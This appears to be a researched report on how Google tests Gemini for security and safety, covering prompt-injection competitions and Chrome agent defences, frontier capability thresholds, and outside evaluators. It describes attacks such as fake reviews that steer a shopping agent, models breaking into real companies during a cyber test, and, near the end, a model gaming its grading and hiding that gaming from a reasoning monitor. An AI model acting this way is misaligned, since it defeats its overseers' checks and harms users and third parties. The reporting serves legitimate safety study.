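In the competition, a participant who failed 19 times and then found an attack that always worked would have an ASR of 5%. Under DeepMind's method, the same attack might score 100%. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than a real attacker would. Participants did have that advantage, but the averages also include many clumsy attempts, which lower the figures.

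The models' ranking is more useful than their attack success rates. Over 50 independent tries, an attacker has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once against a model with an 8.5% rate, and a 22% chance against one with a 0.5% rate. The participants couldn't deliberately target Google's model because the platform hid the models' names. Most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and a model's attack success rate.

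There are still reasons to be cautious about the result. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reason before answering, but the researchers switched this off for the rest. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, which had models in the competition and helped design it, and none lists Google as an employer. The competition is therefore not a fully independent test of Google, though that doesn't make the result wrong. It also didn't include Gemini 3 or Gemini 4. Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat it every quarter with current models.

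Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated, which agrees with the lesson from DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and highly vulnerable. Some attack strategies also worked across several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so an attacker may be able to develop an attack on one company's model and use it on another's.

### Attacks on Chrome's agent

Google has also built automated attacks against Gemini in the Chrome browser, where it can now act as an agent and carry out tasks such as shopping across several websites. Prompt injection is especially hard to avoid there. An email assistant processes a stranger's text when somebody sends a message, but a browsing agent processes it on almost every page, in reviews, comments and advertisements.

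Security researchers write a varied initial set of attacks on Chrome's agent, and language models expand the set by producing new versions. SecurityWeek reports that the system then builds malicious websites in a sandbox. Google gives priority to attacks with a broad reach or a serious effect. It is therefore concerned about advertisements and user-posted content, because an attacker can use them to reach many people on a popular site without breaking into it or persuading anyone to visit an unfamiliar one.

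Starting from human examples gives the search more variety than a single scenario about a stolen secret. But the models may produce many versions of what the researchers had already thought of, which can look like a thorough test while leaving other kinds of attack untried.

The agent has several defences against these attacks. In line with its principles for agents, Google combines fixed rules with checks by models. A classifier checks each page for injected instructions while the agent plans its next step. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it if it doesn't fit what the user wanted. Fixed limits called Agent Origin Sets restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task. The user also has to confirm sensitive steps, such as payments, social media posts and the use of saved passwords.

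Google keeps the critic away from untrusted content, so an attacker can't simply write instructions to it on a web page. The attacker can still influence what the agent proposes. Suppose a user asks for running shoes under $100, and a fake review leads the agent to propose buying a pair from a dishonest seller. The critic would receive a proposal that matches the user's request. The seller's site would be relevant to the task, so the origin limits might allow it too. The only remaining safeguard would be the confirmation, when the user would have to notice that something was wrong with the seller.

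An attack that sent the agent to the user's bank would be much easier to stop, because it would have nothing to do with shoes. A good automated test therefore has to include harmful actions that closely resemble the task, as Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios did. Google doesn't say in its February 2026 account of the Chrome attacks whether they include such actions, and it gives no success rate.

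The Chrome tests come closer to the finished product than DeepMind's email test because they attack an agent that has its defences in place. According to Google Cloud, they run continuously. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for a verified breach of the agent's security boundaries, which gives people who think differently from its own testers a reason to look for tricks the automated tests have missed.

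## How the work is divided between the AI Red Team, Google DeepMind and others

Suppose Google adds a feature to Gemini that answers a user's email. Three groups would test for different risks, and the feature could pass any one group's tests and fail the others'. The AI Red Team would test whether a stranger could use the feature to steal the user's messages or get into other Google systems. The Content Adversarial Red Team (CART) would test whether somebody could get it to write hate speech or encourage self-harm. Google DeepMind's frontier evaluators would test whether the underlying model could help somebody mount a major cyberattack or would tamper with the software that monitors it.

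| | AI Red Team | CART | DeepMind's frontier evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker use an AI feature to cause a security breach? | Can somebody make a product produce harmful content? | Does a model have dangerous capabilities or tendencies? |
| Place in Google | Security, beside the traditional Red Team | Probably Trust and Safety | Google DeepMind, which builds the models |
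| Methods | Simulated attacks from start to finish | Open-ended probing by specialists, with automated help | Benchmarks, expert probing, and tasks that tempt a model to misbehave |
| Timing | Before release, and on systems already in use | Mainly before launch | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after large improvements |
| Published output | Methods and invented examples | Numbers of exercises | Safety reports on major models, with some scores |

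The split between security and content comes from Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), which describes the AI Red Team and CART side by side. The report doesn't name the department CART belongs to. It is most likely Trust and Safety, since that department handles content safety and its vice president, Laurie Richardson, introduces the reports that contain CART's figures.

### CART and the Novel AI Testing team

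CART's specialists imitate people who want to misuse a product. They work without a fixed script because they are looking for problems that standard evaluations miss. A standard evaluation of an image generator might submit a set list of requests for violent pictures and count the refusals. A CART tester could instead ask for a harmless scene, then request small changes one at a time until the generator makes a picture it would have refused at the start. Under Fabian and Crisp's definitions, much of this is adversarial testing, though Google calls it red teaming.

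By February 2025, CART had conducted over 150 exercises. A year later, Google reported that CART had completed over 350 in 2025 alone, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Neither number includes the AI Red Team's exercises, and Google has never published a count of those.

The two kinds of exercise probably differ greatly in size. CART's 2025 total averages almost seven a week, which would be very hard to sustain if each one were a full simulated break-in. Google doesn't define what it counts as an exercise, so the rise from 150 to 350 might reflect more testing, smaller exercises, or the automated tools that CART now uses alongside its human testers.

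Some products are hard to test with prompts alone. Personal Intelligence, for example, lets Gemini draw on data from a user's other Google services, so the same question may get a harmful answer for some users but not others. Google formed its Novel AI Testing team to lead large-scale evaluations of systems like this and of advanced agents. For personalised products, the team has built tests that change with the context.

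Google has also built a sandbox that imitates websites, long interactions and current attacks, so that testers can test agents without running them on the public internet. In February 2026 Google was adding "Buddy Agents", programs that log what the tested agent does and check in real time whether it follows the rules. This work overlaps with the AI Red Team's, because an agent that obeys a hostile web page has both a security and a safety problem. Google hasn't explained who takes charge when both teams could test the same agent.

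### Critical Capability Levels

DeepMind tests its strongest models under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Google published the original framework in May 2024 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The framework relies mainly on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model could increase the risk of severe harm without added safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model might lead to such harm, then the minimum abilities it would need.

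The CCLs cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and machine-learning research. Google includes research because a model that greatly speeds up AI development could leave society less able to manage the other risks. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances.

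The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a new frontier model's first release outside Google, evaluators run "early warning evaluations" of the relevant abilities. They give the model tools and extra computing power, since its eventual users may do the same.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold. Google sets this below the CCL, so that a later version is unlikely to reach the CCL before the next full assessment.
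3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL and prepares a response, usually more safeguards.
4. If the model has reached the CCL itself, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. For this it uses a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and it also considers how well it has protected the model's weights.
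5. Google repeats the assessment if a later version is different enough to undermine its earlier conclusion.

A small release to trusted testers may go ahead without the full assessment if Google considers the risk low.

Google leaves itself considerable discretion at the fourth step and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. It can consider what other companies already offer, so if a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

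### A worked case: Gemini 3 Pro and cyberattacks

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 after testing it against an earlier version of the framework. For the cyber CCL, Google assessed whether the model would give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, government espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage. One or two experts per case estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could automate.

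Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $200,000 to exploit a flaw in the victim's software. A model that did this phase for free would cut the total cost by only 20%, while one that halved the cost of every phase would cut it by 50%, even if it couldn't complete any phase alone. A high score on one skill is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help with the whole attack.

DeepMind then gave Gemini 3 Pro challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set, but none of the 13 newer ones from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro already had, but not the CCL. Google kept its safeguards against cyber misuse in place and judged the model acceptable to release.

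The score of zero offers limited reassurance because there were only 13 challenges. If they were a random sample of tasks of that kind, a model able to solve a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). Google allows a safety margin for this uncertainty by treating a model as though it might have reached a CCL if it can't rule that out.

Google had used that rule a few months earlier. It couldn't at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but further analysis convinced it that the model hadn't. Google revised the framework in September 2025, and under the new version Gemini 3 Pro didn't even reach the CBRN alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory biology. Google says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, since answering questions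 about biology is much easier than making a weapon. But Google sets the thresholds, revises them and assesses its own models against them, so outside checking matters most for such changes.

### Who can stop a release

Google says DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Risk experts and forums for particular kinds of application separately review products built on those models. The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior managers and Alphabet board members, is above these reviewers and advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most mental work).

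In 2025 Google reported that executives with expertise in responsible AI decide on launches, weighing test results, safeguards and risks. In the same report, Google wrote that the AI Red Team "recommends improvements". No public source describes the team as having a seat on Launch Review, a vote on a product or the power to delay one. Curry and Beanish describe the team's testing before release, and Fabian has commented on launches, but none of them says the team makes the decision.

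A serious finding could still hold up a launch, because Google's launch requirements include security. The red team would have to persuade the reviewers, which makes the attack narrative more important. One argument for keeping the team advisory is that engineers might be less willing to show their weakest code to colleagues who could cancel the launch. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell how often the reviewers overrule the red team on a serious finding.

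A developer concerned about a model's capabilities can also release it to only some users. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. An attacker would value that ability as much as a defender would, which is a good reason to vet the first users.

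### How findings pass between the teams

The best-documented link between DeepMind and the AI Red Team is the team's use of DeepMind's research on new attacks. The team also shares its findings with Google's researchers when they work together on a weakness that has no known fix.

The Workspace team has a more regular arrangement, the shared catalogue of attacks that Gavish describes. An attack that DeepMind's automated system found against Gemini alone could be reused from the catalogue to test Gmail with all its defences switched on.

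The Frontier Safety Framework gives the two sides another reason to cooperate. Many of DeepMind's safeguards, such as monitoring and closing abusive accounts, work only while Google runs the model. Someone who stole the weights could ignore these safeguards, so Google considers the security of the weights when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Google says that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing but doesn't name the testers.

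Exfiltration is one of the six attacks the AI Red Team simulates, so the team's exercises could provide some of the best evidence on whether a model's weights are secure. If the team could reach a frontier model's weights from an ordinary engineer's laptop, a safety case that assumed the weights were secure would be wrong, even if the model had behaved well in DeepMind's tests.

### Outside evaluators

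Google gives the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to its models. It also obtained assessments of Gemini 3 from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. The outside work covers several areas, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Google says the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro chose their own methods. Google selected the groups, reviewed their findings and wrote the public summary, which doesn't name the group behind each result. The groups tested an earlier version of the model, though Google's own tests showed no material change in capability between that version and the final one.

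The outside evaluators' results generally agreed with Google's own. In a red-teaming exercise on chemical and biological threats, they found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training. It was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes made things worse, because its answers lacked detail. Evaluators of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

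Google also looked at early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested how much language models helped novices with physical laboratory work compared with the internet alone. Such a trial measures danger better than a written test, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. But it used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

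These evaluators provide a check that the AI Red Team lacks, since no outside group is known to have assessed its exercises. The check is still limited, because readers would have to rely on Google's summary to learn that an evaluator had strongly disagreed with Google, unless the evaluator was free to publish its own account.

### The AI bug bounty

In 2025 Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program, a bug bounty that pays outsiders who report security flaws. Its rules are separate from those of Google's existing bounty for ordinary software. Google wants reports of serious problems such as rogue actions, data exfiltration and manipulation of the context a model works from. These problems are much closer to the AI Red Team's concerns than to CART's.

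The main reward figure Google has given is the $20,000 maximum for Chrome's agent. In its 2026 report, Google describes the programme's purpose and scope, but not how much it has paid out or what the researchers found. Even a yearly count of valid reports would help show how much outsiders found after Google's own teams had finished.

Google also takes part in live hacking events such as DEF CON and its own Escal8, and funds targeted research. Outsiders have a clear advantage over the AI Red Team because they haven't absorbed the company's assumptions about how its products work. Somebody like Yair may notice that an attacker could get in through a phone notification.

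### When Gemini broke into three companies

In May 2026 the security company Irregular was testing the hacking skills of Gemini models when they got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of three real companies. Google confirmed this in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. According to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Irregular had planned a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a hacker tries to retrieve hidden text from a practice target. Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies.

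Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also breached outside systems during Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular considers all these breaches part of the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with the contractor that left the test systems connected to the internet, even though the models' instructions described a simulation. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) also traces Google's incidents to the same test environment defects that had affected the other companies.

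Constantin argues that this was a failure of containment and supplier management, not an escape by four separate models. The argument is persuasive about the cause, because a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise is doing what the testers asked when it attacks the systems it can reach. But the break-ins are also some evidence of the models' capability, since they got into systems that nobody had built as an exercise. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the three companies had defended themselves.

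Irregular informed the developers in late July. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents didn't require public disclosure, and Google was the last of the four to confirm them. A business deciding whether to give a Gemini agent access to its network would surely want to know that the model had attacked other companies' systems after mistaking them for part of a test, even if, as Google could argue, Gemini took nothing and the contractor's set-up was at fault.

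The evaluation fits best with DeepMind's frontier testing, because it measured what Gemini could do as an attacker. The AI Red Team instead studies how people could attack or misuse Google's AI. Its rules also limit it to Alphabet's own systems, so it couldn't have probed Irregular's test environment for a way out, even though a red team would be good at finding one.

Google's sandbox for agents, announced three months before the break-ins, is meant to protect the public internet from this kind of accident, but it can't do so when a test runs elsewhere. An agreement with each contractor could close that gap by letting Google's security staff check the test environment before Gemini runs in it. They could start by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine.

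### Sabotage and gaming in Gemini 4 Argon

DeepMind also studies what a model tends to do when it has a chance to misbehave, to learn whether it might cause harm with no attacker involved. The AI Red Team's six attacks, by contrast, all start with a person who wants to exploit or steal a model.

The researchers use honeypots, a computer security term for decoys that lure intruders. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes coding tasks set in DeepMind's real internal research code, where a model can tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning. Finishing the task gives the model no reason to touch the monitor. The researchers add no artificial flaws to the code, because models are getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently when they do.

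A test's wording can also distort its result. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* mentions other DeepMind tests in which sabotage became less common after phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" were removed. Some of the original sabotage may therefore have been a response to a scenario that sounded like science fiction.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that score well, and a model can sometimes raise its score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead.

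Google also examined what happens when training penalises a model for admitting to such tricks. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the Argon safety report. The data came from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The grading in that run put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

| | Change during the run |
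|---|---|
| Words associated with gaming in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with gaming | Up 26% |
| Share of gaming that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone relying on the model's reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, but the solutions suggested it was growing. If the solution features are a fair guide to how much gaming occurred, 100 cases at the start would have become 126 by the end. Cases the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 (36.4% of 126). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model mentioned its tricks at about the same rate throughout.

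Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The finding also matters for Google's joint research with the UK AI Security Institute, which includes ways to monitor a model's reasoning. Monitoring is of little use if the model learns during training to leave out what the monitor is meant to detect.

The Argon report also covers several questions that would be out of place in a red team exercise. One is whether the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, which would make it seem less dangerous than it is. Another is how far AI has taken over AI research. Google found no significant acceleration of the research process from end to end, although models were automating parts of it with people still involved.

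The division between work on attackers and work on misbehaving models may not last. An agent with an engineer's access to Google's code could do much of the same damage as the malicious employees the traditional Red Team simulates. Fabian wants to test whether defenders can spot a malicious agent among legitimate ones. That test would be equally useful whether the agent was under a criminal's control or had begun to sabotage its own monitoring.
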